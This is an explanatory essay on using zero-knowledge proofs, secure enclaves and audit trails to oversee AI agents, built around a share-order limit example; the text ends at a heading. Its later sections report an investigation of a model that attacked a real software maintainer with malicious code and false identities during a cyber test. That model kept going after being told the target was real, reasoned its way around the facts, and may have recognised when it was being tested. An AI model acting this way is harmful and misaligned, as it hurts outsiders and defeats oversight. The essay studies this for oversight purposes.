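# Privacy-preserving proof and auditability in the oversight of AI actions

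## What a proof of compliance shows and what an audit allows

A privacy-preserving proof of compliance is a piece of data that lets an outsider check that a computer system met a stated rule, without seeing the information the system worked on. The mathematics dates from the 1980s, but its use in overseeing AI agents is recent. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf by, for example, sending messages, changing files or buying shares, often without anyone approving each step. Auditors, regulators and customers with a complaint have traditionally found out what happened by reading records. With a proof, they can confirm that the system met the rule but don't see the records, and people disagree about how far this can replace reading them.

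Share trading is a useful example because agents already do it and some of its rules are simple numerical limits. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, announced in May that customers could connect their own AI agents to dedicated trading accounts. By early July, The Information reported, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, a small number compared with the broker's 27.7 million customers. A US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires such brokers to have controls that reject any single order above an appropriate size and limit each customer's total exposure.

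Suppose a client's agent orders $42,000 of shares through a broker whose limit is $50,000 an order. The trade goes through and the shares fall. Some weeks later, a regulator wants to know whether the broker controls its agents' orders, an auditor wants to know whether the broker's account of its controls is right, and the client, who says she never wanted the shares, wants her money back. All three are asking whether the agent acted properly, but each means something different by it.

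### Proving that the order was under the limit

To prove compliance with a rule, someone must first turn the rule into a condition with a yes-or-no answer, which cryptographers call a predicate. Here the predicate is "the order is at most $50,000". The witness is the hidden data that make the predicate true, in this case the figure 42,000 and a random number explained below. Gopalakrishna (2026) built a working system for almost exactly this situation, described in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*. The agent that places a retail client's order proves to a separate risk-checking agent that the order is within a cap. The risk agent learns only that the predicate holds, and receives a commitment and a reference for the log.

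A commitment works like a sealed envelope. In the notation of *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), the committing party takes a message *m* and a fresh random number *ρ* and computes a short value, com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*). The scheme should be hiding, meaning that com reveals nothing about *m*, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same com to two different messages. Without the random number, an outsider who knew that *m* was a whole-dollar amount up to 50,000 could compute the commitment to every possible amount and see which one matched.

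The broker's system now has to convince the verifier that it knows an amount *v* and a random number *r* such that the commitment contains *v* and *v* lies between 0 and 50,000. A zero-knowledge proof does this, and it has three defining properties:

- Completeness: if the order really is for $42,000 and everyone follows the protocol, the verifier accepts, except with negligible probability.
- Soundness: if the order is for $60,000, no amount of cheating gets the proof accepted, again except with negligible probability.
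- Zero knowledge: the verifier could have produced a transcript that looks just like the real one without the witness, so the real one cannot have taught him anything about the amount beyond the fact that it is under the limit.

Gopalakrishna's commitments hide perfectly, which means that for any amount, there exists some random number that would open the commitment to it. "This commitment could contain an amount under $50,000" is therefore true of every commitment, including one the broker made to $60,000. The verifier needs knowledge soundness, which is stronger than ordinary soundness. As Luck and colleagues define it, an accepted proof means the prover actually holds a witness that works. Binding then keeps the prover from holding a second, different witness.

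It may still seem odd that anyone can prove knowledge of a number without showing it. Gopalakrishna gives a toy example of a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, small enough to check by hand. The prover's secret is *x* = 7, and she has published *y* = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 on division by 23. (Everything except the exponents works by remainders on division by 23; the exponents work by remainders on division by 11.)

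1. She picks a random *w* = 3 and sends *a* = 2³ = 8.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, *e* = 5.
3. She answers with *z* = *w* + *ex* = 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals *a* × *yᵉ*. Both sides leave 9, so he accepts.

The random *w* masks the secret in the answer. A cheat who guessed the challenge in advance could choose *z* first and work backwards to an *a* that fits. With only eleven possible challenges, she would succeed about one time in eleven, but real systems use numbers so large that the chance is negligible. The exchange leaks nothing because anyone who chooses the challenge can work backwards in this way to a valid-looking set of *a*, *e* and *z* without knowing *x*. In practice, a hash of the conversation so far replaces the verifier's challenge, so the prover can produce a single file that anyone can check later. The limit proof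 needs more arithmetic, but one of Gopalakrishna's two versions consists of many such exchanges combined.

The regulator, the auditor and the client can each verify that the committed number is no more than 50,000. As Gopalakrishna stresses, the proof does not show whether this is also the number in the broker's order system. It also does not show whether the client wanted the shares, or whether the agent sent nine more orders like it that morning. Further predicates could cover some of this. A cap on the day's total is as easy to state as a cap on one order, but a requirement that the client wanted the shares is harder to state.

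### Proving which program ran

A different route uses a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's own operator cannot read. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how enclaves usually work. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that no software can access. As software loads into the enclave, the chip takes a hash of it, called a measurement. The chip then signs a report containing the measurement with a key whose certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer. Remote attestation means sending that report to someone elsewhere, who compares the measurement with the one they expected.

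The broker could run its limit check in an enclave by publishing the program, loading it and giving the regulator a signed report that the enclave was running that program unaltered. The enclave could also run the agent's safety filters and logging. Gloria Z notes that proving a language model's output with zero-knowledge methods slows the model by several orders of magnitude, and enclaves avoid most of that slowdown. But the report only identifies the program, so someone still has to read the code to decide whether it applies the right limit, and confirm that the published code produces the program the enclave measured.

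The two methods require the verifier to trust different people. With an enclave, the verifier must above all trust the chip maker. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues state this openly in the trust model of *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of remote attestation, where the verifier's policy is to trust a manufacturer or the manufacturer's hardware. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or the power to certify one, could issue valid reports for programs that never ran. The verifier must also trust the operator not to attack a machine in the operator's own building.

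A verifier can accept a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the chip maker or the prover's honesty about the arithmetic, but must assume that a mathematical problem is hard (for Gopalakrishna's system, the discrete logarithm) and that the proof software has no serious bugs. The verifier must also trust whoever wrote the predicate. Gopalakrishna has a governance team sign each one, because an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise register a cap that is far too high and prove that it complied. He also assumes that nobody has compromised the team's signing keys or the gateway that checks the proofs, and that no order can reach the market without passing through that gateway. These are reasonable engineering assumptions, but an outsider has to take the broker's word for them or check them by some means other than the proof.

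### Attestation, audit trail, audit, investigation

Both methods produce an attestation, a checkable statement that an action or computation met some condition. The operator issues it without disclosing the underlying records. People often treat attestations, audit trails, audits and investigations as the same thing, and much of the argument over proofs comes from this confusion.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for payment cards, expects more of an audit trail, which must be sufficient to permit "reconstruction, review, and examination" of a transaction from inception to final results. Gopalakrishna's system keeps a log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so a later edit to any entry breaks the chain. An entry holds the commitment,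 a hash of the proof, the version of the predicate, the agents' identities and the result, but not the amount. The log meets NIST's definition and is tamper-evident, but nobody could reconstruct the $42,000 order from it.

An audit is carried out by someone independent of the operator. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for audits of listed companies and brokers. Its *AS 1105* requires the auditor to gather enough appropriate evidence to support an opinion, and counts as evidence both what supports management's claims and what contradicts them. The auditor chooses the procedures, which may include inspecting documents, questioning staff, asking third parties for written confirmation, redoing a calculation or carrying out a control again herself. A zero-knowledge proof could be part of her evidence, though it is not obvious how she should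 grade it. The standard rates evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence she obtains indirectly, and evidence from independent sources above the company's own. She can check the proof's mathematics directly, but she cannot see the figure inside it, which came from the company.

An investigation starts from a particular event, usually because something went wrong, and its questions change as the answers come in. Robinhood tells customers that if a trade looks off, its support team can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. In the same announcement, Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". So a firm can keep records good enough to investigate one complaint while nobody audits the agents. It could also attach a flawless attestation to every order without keeping the records an investigation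 needs.

### Five abilities that make up auditability

Auditability here means that someone other than the operator can examine what happened, including by asking questions nobody prepared for. It consists of five abilities, and a technique can strengthen one while removing another.

*Tracing a recorded fact to its source.* An auditor who reads "$42,000" in a summary wants to trace it to the order message, and from there to the client's instruction. AS 1105 treats original documents as more reliable than copies or converted versions, whose reliability depends on the controls over copying and conversion. When a company gives the auditor electronic information it received from outside, the auditor must understand where the information came from and test either whether the company changed it or the controls meant to prevent changes.

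AS 1105 separates recalculation, which is checking the arithmetic, from reperformance, which is independently carrying out a procedure that the company's staff originally performed. A stored proof works very well for something close to recalculation, since anyone can verify it again years later and get the same result. To reperform the limit check, an auditor has to start from the order itself, which requires knowing the amount. Repeating the agent's decision to buy is harder still, and full access to the records would not solve the problem. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, pointed out in a June letter to the SEC about agent trading that the output of these models can be difficult to reproduce.

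Luck and colleagues show what can go wrong when the audited party knows the test in advance. They played a dishonest company that had seen the test data before committing to its model, and they forged training data so that the model would pass. It scored over 99% on the audit dataset and under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. They did this without breaking any cryptography. The proof was correct, but it covered a test result that didn't reflect how the model performed on new data. Their remedy is for the auditor to use test data independent of the model and its training. A check on a single order leaves less room for such tricks, because preparation can't change whether a $42,000 order is below a $50,000 limit. But if each order is checked only on its own, an agent can buy $200,000 of shares in five orders of $40,000 and every proof will verify, so someone also has to think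 to check the total.

A proof about one order gives no information about orders that have no proof. Accountants use "completeness" to mean that nothing has been left out (cryptographers use the term differently), and AS 1105 requires auditors to test both the accuracy and the completeness of information a company produces, or the controls over them. Gloria Z similarly distinguishes between AI data centre declarations that are accurate, those that show adherence to policy, and those that cover everything. An enclave can produce accurate reports about itself while the same machine runs a second, unmonitored program. Gopalakrishna has the trading system refuse any order that arrives without a proof, which works as long as that system is the only way to trade.

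In a dispute, the client has to persuade someone else, perhaps an arbitrator or a judge, that the agent did something it should not have done and that she lost money as a result. She needs evidence that she can obtain, that a non-specialist can follow, and that bears on her complaint. A proof that the order was under $50,000 supports the broker's case.

The auditor relies most on tracing, repeating and checking completeness, because she is responsible for an opinion on the whole set of records. The regulator relies more on asking questions no one prepared for and noticing what is missing. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond the user's actual or intended authority, and that complicated multi-step reasoning makes outcomes hard to trace. A check on order size would detect neither problem. The regulator may also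 doubt the limit itself. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* guidance cites firms that had not set reasonable order limits before trading, and a proof takes the $50,000 limit as given.

The client is in the weakest position of the three. She needs the record as evidence and to trace the order back to what she told the agent, but she normally has no power to demand the broker's files until a dispute is under way. Foster and Sherman asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended order-size limits, transaction logs and customer dispute processes, which they listed as separate safeguards. A zero-knowledge proof strengthens the order-size limit, but the client would have to look to the logs and dispute processes for help.

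Some argue that operators should prove compliance wherever a rule allows it and keep the underlying data to themselves. Others argue that independent investigators must be able to read the records of what an agent did, whatever proofs the operator provides. A third position is that operators should seal full records at the time of the action, so that nobody can alter them, and open them only under conditions set in advance.

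## The case for proving compliance without disclosure

People who want operators to prove compliance and keep their data private usually start from the failings of disclosure. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued that publishing a system's source code was often neither necessary nor sufficient. They were disagreeing with what they saw as the dominant view among legal scholars, that more transparency would deal with mistaken or unfair decisions by computers. Most people can't read code, and even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading it. If the system learned its rule from data, the code shows only how it learned. Disclosure can also do damage. Revealing how the tax authority picks returns to audit could help tax cheats avoid detection, and a lender can't fully explain a credit decision without revealing somebody's finances.

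A person can know a public rule and still doubt that anyone followed it in her case. A traveller pulled aside at an airport may know that the computer is supposed to pick people at random, yet suspect that an official picked her. Kroll and colleagues wanted authorities to show "procedural regularity", meaning that they decide every case under the same announced rules. An authority would commit to its rule before using it, then prove for each decision that it had followed that rule. They applied this to the US diversity visa lottery. A department that commits to its program and its source of random numbers before the draw can later prove to a losing entrant that it ran the draw honestly, without showing her anyone else's application.

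*Accountable Algorithms* treats proofs as an aid to oversight, not a replacement for it. It calls for systems designed to produce the evidence an overseer will need, and it warns that an authority can apply a bad rule consistently. According to Kroll's summary, the method supports "meaningful after-the-fact oversight" even if the authority keeps all or part of its policy secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the idea to court-ordered surveillance. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their surveillance actions and prove in zero knowledge that they had behaved consistently, without revealing anything to the targets of investigations.

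The case now includes broader claims than it did then. Auditors usually test a sample of transactions, whereas a computer can attach a proof to every one. The person checking the proofs sees no customer data or trade secrets, so the two sides don't need to find an outsider they both trust with that information. Once the operator has published a commitment, it can't change the underlying record without being detected. How well these claims hold up depends heavily on what the operator is proving.

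### Auditing a model from outside

Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a company trained its image model on her pictures. She could ask for an independent auditor, but the auditor would need access to the company's data and model, specialist knowledge of machine learning, and security good enough to protect the secrets. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, thought that in many cases no such auditor exists whom both sides would accept. Their system, ZkAudit, does without one:

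1. The company commits to each training example and posts the commitments publicly.
2. It uses a public source of random bits to decide the order in which training will go through the examples. Otherwise it could plant hidden behaviour in the model by choosing the order itself.
3. It trains the model, which means repeatedly adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. For each batch of examples, it produces a proof that it calculated the adjustment correctly from the committed data and the previous weights.
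4. It publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights. Anyone who checks them knows that the hidden weights came from the hidden data.
5. Someone with a question writes it as a function of the data and the weights. The company runs the function, publishes the answer, and proves that it used the same data and weights as before.

The last step partly answers the common objection that proofs only cover questions prepared in advance. The photographer can think of her question long after training has finished. She still has to express it as something a computer can calculate from the committed data, and the company has to agree to run it or be compelled to by law. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues accept that a company may refuse, for instance if the calculation would print out the training data.

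The researchers tested three kinds of audit. In the copyright audit, the company proves that each training image differs enough from the photographer's, based on features a program extracts from the pictures. This cost $108 in computing time for a set of 1,020 flower photographs, or about 11 cents an image. The censorship audit used a film recommender to check whether the service ranked a given item lower than the model's own scores implied. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, while getting within one point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. The counterfactual audit tested how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings. It required proving the training twice and cost $8,456.

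Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the average cost of auditing the accounts of an S&P 500 company, which they give as $13 million. The comparison makes ZkAudit look better than it should, because the $13 million pays for an opinion on a whole company, and much of the work goes into finding out which questions to ask. The $8,456 pays for the answer to one question about a recommender with about 6,000 users. Still, the comparison suggests that, for models of this size, cost is a poor reason for refusing to answer a specific question. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, so any customer, rival or journalist could do it.

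The method's designers acknowledge that it reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against someone tampering with the training data before the company commits to it. They add that an auditor of a real social network would have to be convinced that the inputs were valid and that the company had prepared them correctly for the model.

### A lender's credit scores

Financial regulators often need to know only whether a firm used the model they approved. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for such cases called ZKMLOps. (MLOps, or machine learning operations, is the work of deploying and maintaining models.) In the paper's main example, a lender must convince an audit firm that its credit scores come from the declared model, without revealing the model or the sensitive data behind it.

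The audit firm sends a request, and the lender's engineers write down what they will prove, which proof system they will use and which weaknesses they accept. In the example, they accept a system that a large enough quantum computer could break, because they expect a credit audit to matter for only five to ten years. The lender then commits to a bundle containing the model's weights and the model, rewritten as additions and multiplications so that the proof system can handle it. It also commits to a set of inputs that the regulator has approved. For each score under audit, it proves that the committed model produces that score from an approved input. The auditor receives the proof, a key for checking it and the two commitments, and combines them with her other evidence before deciding whether the lender complied.

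Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a small neural network, with 7,800 parameters, on a public dataset of German credit applicants. Proving one score took 0.74 seconds on a workstation, about 100,000 times longer than the 6.7 millionths of a second it took to run the network without a proof.

Given that ratio, they recommend full zero-knowledge auditing mainly for audits on demand, where someone questions a particular decision, the auditor isn't online when the lender makes the proof, other people may want to check the same evidence months later, and nobody wants to rely on a chip maker. For a steady stream of decisions, they would have the lender prove a sample and put the rest into a hash chain so that nobody can change them afterwards. They prefer enclaves where the parties trust the hardware. In the studies they cite, running in an enclave took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as an unprotected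 run.

This is in some tension with the claim that proofs can cover every action. A lender that proves one decision in a thousand has gone back to sampling. For a model this small, though, covering every decision looks feasible. A million scores at 0.74 seconds each would take one workstation less than nine days, which seems reasonable for a lender making a million loan decisions.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also caution that proofs relocate trust rather than remove it. The auditor no longer relies on the lender's honesty about the calculation, but she now relies on the cryptography and on the committed model being the one that scores customers. They cite the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran their engines differently during emissions tests, as a warning about software that behaves well only under audit. ZKMLOps can't rule this out by itself, because a dishonest lender could keep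 proving things about the approved model while using a different one to score its customers. The lender would also need something like remote attestation to show which program was running.

### The order limit, worked through

A limit on a share order is much easier to prove than a model's output. Take the order for $42,000 and the limit of $50,000. Gopalakrishna uses a form of commitment that allows anyone to do arithmetic on hidden numbers. It needs two fixed public values, *G* and *H*, which can be added and multiplied by ordinary numbers but can't feasibly be divided to get those numbers back. The agent placing the order picks a random number *r* and publishes

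*C* = 42,000 × *G* + *r* × *H*

The verifier knows the limit, so she can subtract *C* from it herself:

*D* = 50,000 × *G* − *C* = 8,000 × *G* − *r* × *H*

*D* is a commitment to 8,000, the room left under the limit. The verifier doesn't know this number, but she calculated *D* from *C*, so the agent can't substitute another. The agent proves that the numbers inside *C* and *D* both lie between 0 and 2³² − 1, or about 4.3 billion. The two numbers add up to 50,000 and neither is negative, so neither can be more than 50,000.

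If the order were for $53,000, *D* would contain −3,000. But this arithmetic has no negative numbers. It wraps around, like a clock, at a prime number *q* with more than seventy digits, so −3,000 becomes *q* − 3,000. That is far more than 4.3 billion, so the statement about *D* is false and the agent can't feasibly produce a proof that the verifier will accept. The check on *C* prevents the agent from committing to a negative amount. Committing to −1,000 would leave 51,000 in *D*, which is within the range, but −1,000 itself would wrap around to a number far above the range and fail the check on *C*.

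In the simpler of Gopalakrishna's two versions, the agent proves that a hidden number is in the range by first writing it in binary. For example, 42,000 is 32,768 + 8,192 + 1,024 + 16, so four of its 32 binary digits are 1 and the others are 0. The agent commits to each digit separately and proves that each is either 0 or 1. The digits, each multiplied by its power of two, must add up to the number in *C*, and 32 binary digits cannot represent a number as large as *q* − 3,000.

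The agent must prove that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. It relies on the fact that anyone who picks the challenge in advance can fake an exchange in Schnorr's protocol. The agent runs two exchanges, one for "this digit is 0" and one for "this digit is 1", faking the false one and answering the true one honestly. The two challenges must add up to a number outside the agent's control, so it can choose one of them in advance but not both. An onlooker sees two valid exchanges and can't tell which is fake. If the digit were 2, the agent would have to fake both, which it can't do. Gopalakrishna made 2,000 random attempts at this forgery and none succeeded, though he regards the test as a check on his software, since the security rests on the mathematics.

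His faster version uses Bulletproofs, a published method that makes the proof much shorter. On one virtual processor core, proving that a number lay in the 32-bit range took 6.2 milliseconds and checking the proof took 1.0 millisecond. The proof was 608 bytes long. The digit-by-digit version took 749 milliseconds to prove the same thing, and its proof was 28.3 kilobytes. An order limit involves two range statements, so proving them one after the other would take the agent about 12 milliseconds. At that speed, a single core could prove compliance for nearly seven million orders a day. For simple numerical limits, these figures support the claim that a proof can cover every action.

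According to Gopalakrishna, an agent that has to satisfy another agent's check currently sends either the raw data or a sentence claiming that it has checked. That claim is weak evidence because the agent may have got the sum wrong, or an attacker may have manipulated it through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. An agent under an attacker's control can still make a false claim about a $60,000 order, but it can't produce a valid proof to support it.

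Gopalakrishna keeps order amounts out of the log because ordinary logs duplicate sensitive values and so become another database that someone can steal. He connects this to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, under which firms should process only the personal data that a purpose requires. A risk check that needs only a yes or no doesn't need the order amount. Each proof is tied to one order, one version of the rule and one pair of agents, and attempts to reuse a proof for a different order failed. A burst of limit checks still shows that somebody is trading heavily. Each log entry holds only a hash of the proof, so anyone who wants to recheck the proof years later needs a copy of it.

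Gopalakrishna has governance staff sign each predicate so that a compromised agent can't set its own limit. The software that checks the proofs also checks this signature, both when staff publish a predicate and every time it reads one. In tests, it rejected a predicate with no signature and another signed with the wrong key. When staff change the limit, proofs made under the old version stop working. Gopalakrishna lets firms decide who should set the limits and whether a failed proof should block the order or send it to a person.

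Those staff work for the broker, so their signature may not reassure a regulator much. But she at least knows the limit, because she needs it to calculate *D*.

### When the rule is secret too

Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad (2026) propose hiding the rule as well. Their *ERC-8354*, published in July, is a draft standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain where programs called smart contracts hold and transfer money. Everyone can see what an agent does on Ethereum, so the draft protects the policy that allowed the action. Their model is something like a corporate expense card, where the card network checks every purchase against fraud rules that it shows to neither the cardholder nor the shop, because "a published fraud rule is a published evasion guide".

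Under the draft, whoever sets the policy publishes a hash of the complete set of rules. When an agent proposes an action, the policy-setter's software checks it against the rules. If the rules allow it, the software produces a proof that works once, before an expiry date, for that agent and that action. A smart contract checks the proof before the action can proceed. The program that reads the rules stays the same, and the rules are part of the witness, so the policy-setter can change them every week without anyone installing a new verifier.

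The verifier learns that the policy-setter had committed to some set of rules, that the agreed program applied them to this action, and that the answer was "allow", but not whether the rules forbid anything. Fatonie and colleagues point out that a policy of always saying yes produces valid proofs, and they tell developers not to treat a valid proof as evidence that the policy is safe. If the broker used this system, the regulator would know that the $42,000 order was within the broker's policy, but not whether the policy's limit was $50,000 or $50 million. An agent that the system turns down also can't tell whether the rule was harsh or a fair rule was applied wrongly.

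The commitment is still useful because the policy-setter can later show the rules to an auditor, who can hash them and check whether the result matches the hash on record for the day in question. This is why the draft uses a plain hash, without the random number usually included in a commitment. If the rules are short enough for an outsider to guess, the policy-setter has to add random padding. The draft also forbids overwriting old versions, since an auditor looking at a past decision needs the rules that applied at the time.

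Fatonie and colleagues encourage policy-setters to announce who can force them to reveal their rules, on what grounds and how quickly. They would treat a policy-setter that never reveals its rules to anybody as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps". This is a large concession for anyone who thinks proof can replace inspection, because if nobody outside ever reads the policy, the proofs show only that its owner is consistent. The problem would be worse under *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, an earlier proposal for governments, in which the public could verify that secret records complied with secret rules.

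### What it costs to prove that a language model ran

Checking an order limit involves a couple of numbers, but a language model does billions of calculations for each word or part of a word it produces, and the proof has to account for all the intermediate results. The arithmetic is also poorly suited to proofs, because AI chips are fast due to their use of short, approximate numbers, while proof systems need exact whole numbers that can be 256 binary digits long. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models.

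By November the results were more mixed. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected developers' reports of the resources different systems required and ran several of the systems themselves. The table compares some of these figures with those for the smaller proofs described above. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write, and fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.

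| What the operator proves | Size of model | Time to prove | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number lies in a 32-bit range | no model | 0.0062 seconds | Gopalakrishna |
| A credit score came from the committed model | 7,800 parameters | 0.74 seconds | Scaramuzza and colleagues |
| A small language model wrote a text | 270 million | about 0.7 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues |
| A large language model wrote a text | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token | Xia and colleagues |
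| A large language model processed 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

These figures come from different machines and security settings, so they allow only rough comparisons. Still, the 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model is about 130,000 times as long as the range proof. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens took 48 seconds, or 249 times as long as running it. Proving all 32 layers of the model would take about 25 minutes. A single fine-tuning step took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long to prove as to perform. Proving a frontier model's complete training run would take far more computation.

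The 31-billion-parameter result looks anomalous because it is far faster than the results for smaller models. Attestable, a startup, reported in August that it had reached 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At that rate a 500-token answer would take less than ten seconds. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis of the announcement by the IT company noze, listed some conditions. The system handled at most 16,000 tokens at a time, a sixteenth of what Gemma 4 can take, and it rounded the numbers in the model's main calculations to integers. As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't analyse its soundness. That omission matters a lot because the appeal of these proofs is that nobody has to take the prover's word for anything.

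The broker doesn't need a computationally intensive proof of the whole model run to show that an order is within its limit, because the limit applies however the agent arrived at the order. Such a proof would be useful if, for example, the client suspected that the broker had secretly replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one. It would show that the committed model produced this order from this input, but not that buying the shares was sensible.

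Even proving that a provider hasn't substituted a cheaper model is difficult. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the provider keeps the advertised design and number of parameters but chooses weights that make most of the calculation trivial. The proof still verifies, but the customer gets the work of a much smaller model. The customer would be safer if the commitment referred to weights that an independent party had already tested.

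To reduce the computation needed for proofs, Xia and colleagues suggest that operators commit to a model's intermediate results as they go, and prove only the steps that someone asks about or that come up in a random draw. Committing to results takes much less computation than proving that they are right. They cite a system that does something similar for fine-tuning, although it re-runs the sampled steps in trusted hardware instead of using zero-knowledge proofs. The system made training 11 to 36% slower. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, because an operator can only prove something later if it has kept the data.

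## The case for records that investigators can read

An operator that has kept the data needed for a later proof could also let investigators read it. People who want investigators to have that right point out that serious failures are often ones nobody wrote a check for. Whoever writes a predicate usually has in mind failures they have seen before or can easily imagine, and the proof can't reveal any others. An investigator with the records can start from something odd, form a guess about it, and change the question when the guess turns out wrong.

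In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to investigate one of its own tests. It had set AI agents the task of breaking into a simulated computer network and finding protected data. To see what the models could do at their best, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, some of them aimed at real people. Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world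 harm.

Mythos 5 broke no obvious written rule. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended. The exercise had a list of what was out of bounds, but the maintainer wasn't on it, since nobody would think to list a stranger. A proof that the agent had respected the list would therefore not have protected the maintainer. A rule allowing contact only with named addresses might have stopped the attack, unless those addresses had included the code-sharing site as a source of tools. AISI is now adding finer network controls, but it decided on them after finding out what had happened.

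### Reading the transcripts and changing the facts

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's fuller report from October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to work out why the model had done it. They had complete, unredacted transcripts, including the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works out what to do next. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read these, while a larger group saw redacted versions. In the transcripts, Mythos 5 called its targets "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. This suggested that the model had attacked a real person because it mistook that person for part of the simulation, which would be a fairly innocent explanation.

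To test the explanation, the researchers replayed the run with changed facts. When an agent's history gets too long, software condenses it into a summary and the agent continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its code, replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a second program with no internet access made up realistic responses to the model's actions. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer.

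With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With an added section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. An honest mistake about who the maintainer was can't explain much of this behavior.

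The researchers also examined the model's reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds of bad argument. In the most common, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that somebody had planted the project, though many real developers keep such files. All 15 supported carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training process needed to check this.

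Finally, the researchers ran eight models through 100 new simulated challenges to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models hardly ever did it, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. The researchers therefore couldn't say whether the newer models behaved better or had become better at recognising tests.

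### How far proofs would have got

If AISI had kept the transcripts private and offered outsiders only proofs about them, outsiders might still have had the first warning. "No test machine sent traffic through Tor" is a clear claim, and an operator that suddenly couldn't prove it would have to explain why. But Tor traffic is only a clue, and AISI's staff found the malicious code by reviewing what the agent had done.

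ZkAudit's counterfactual audits already do something similar to the replays on a small scale. A developer could commit to its model, run it on an investigator's edited summary, and prove that the answer came from that model. Even if the computation were feasible for a model like Mythos 5, the investigator would still need to know what to edit. Järviniemi and colleagues knew because they had read the summary and seen how it described the maintainer.

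Once someone has read the records, proofs suit some of the later work quite well. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's follow-up search covered about 40,000 old transcripts. A proof could show that AISI ran the same scan over all of them and published the true count. It could also cover the percentages from the 100 new challenges, though these illustrate the danger of relying on proofs alone. One newer model, Opus 5.5, tried to deliver malicious code in none of its runs. A proof of that figure would be correct, but anyone who saw nothing else would not know that the model often suspected it was being tested.

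A fixed check can also fail when it has access to the full record. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during tests. It tried monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's cyberattack filters would have blocked it, so some checks written in advance do work, at least against familiar kinds of attack.

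Human readers can make the same mistake as the monitors. In July, Anthropic described the first three of these incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After reading the transcripts more closely and running replays with edited evidence, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased. The transcripts hadn't prevented the first error, but nobody could have corrected it without them.

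The AISI inquiry has weaknesses as an example of outside inspection. AISI was investigating a test it had run itself, and much of its evidence came from the model under suspicion, whose chain of thought may not give its real reasons. To get a more independent view, AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents.

### How much access auditors need

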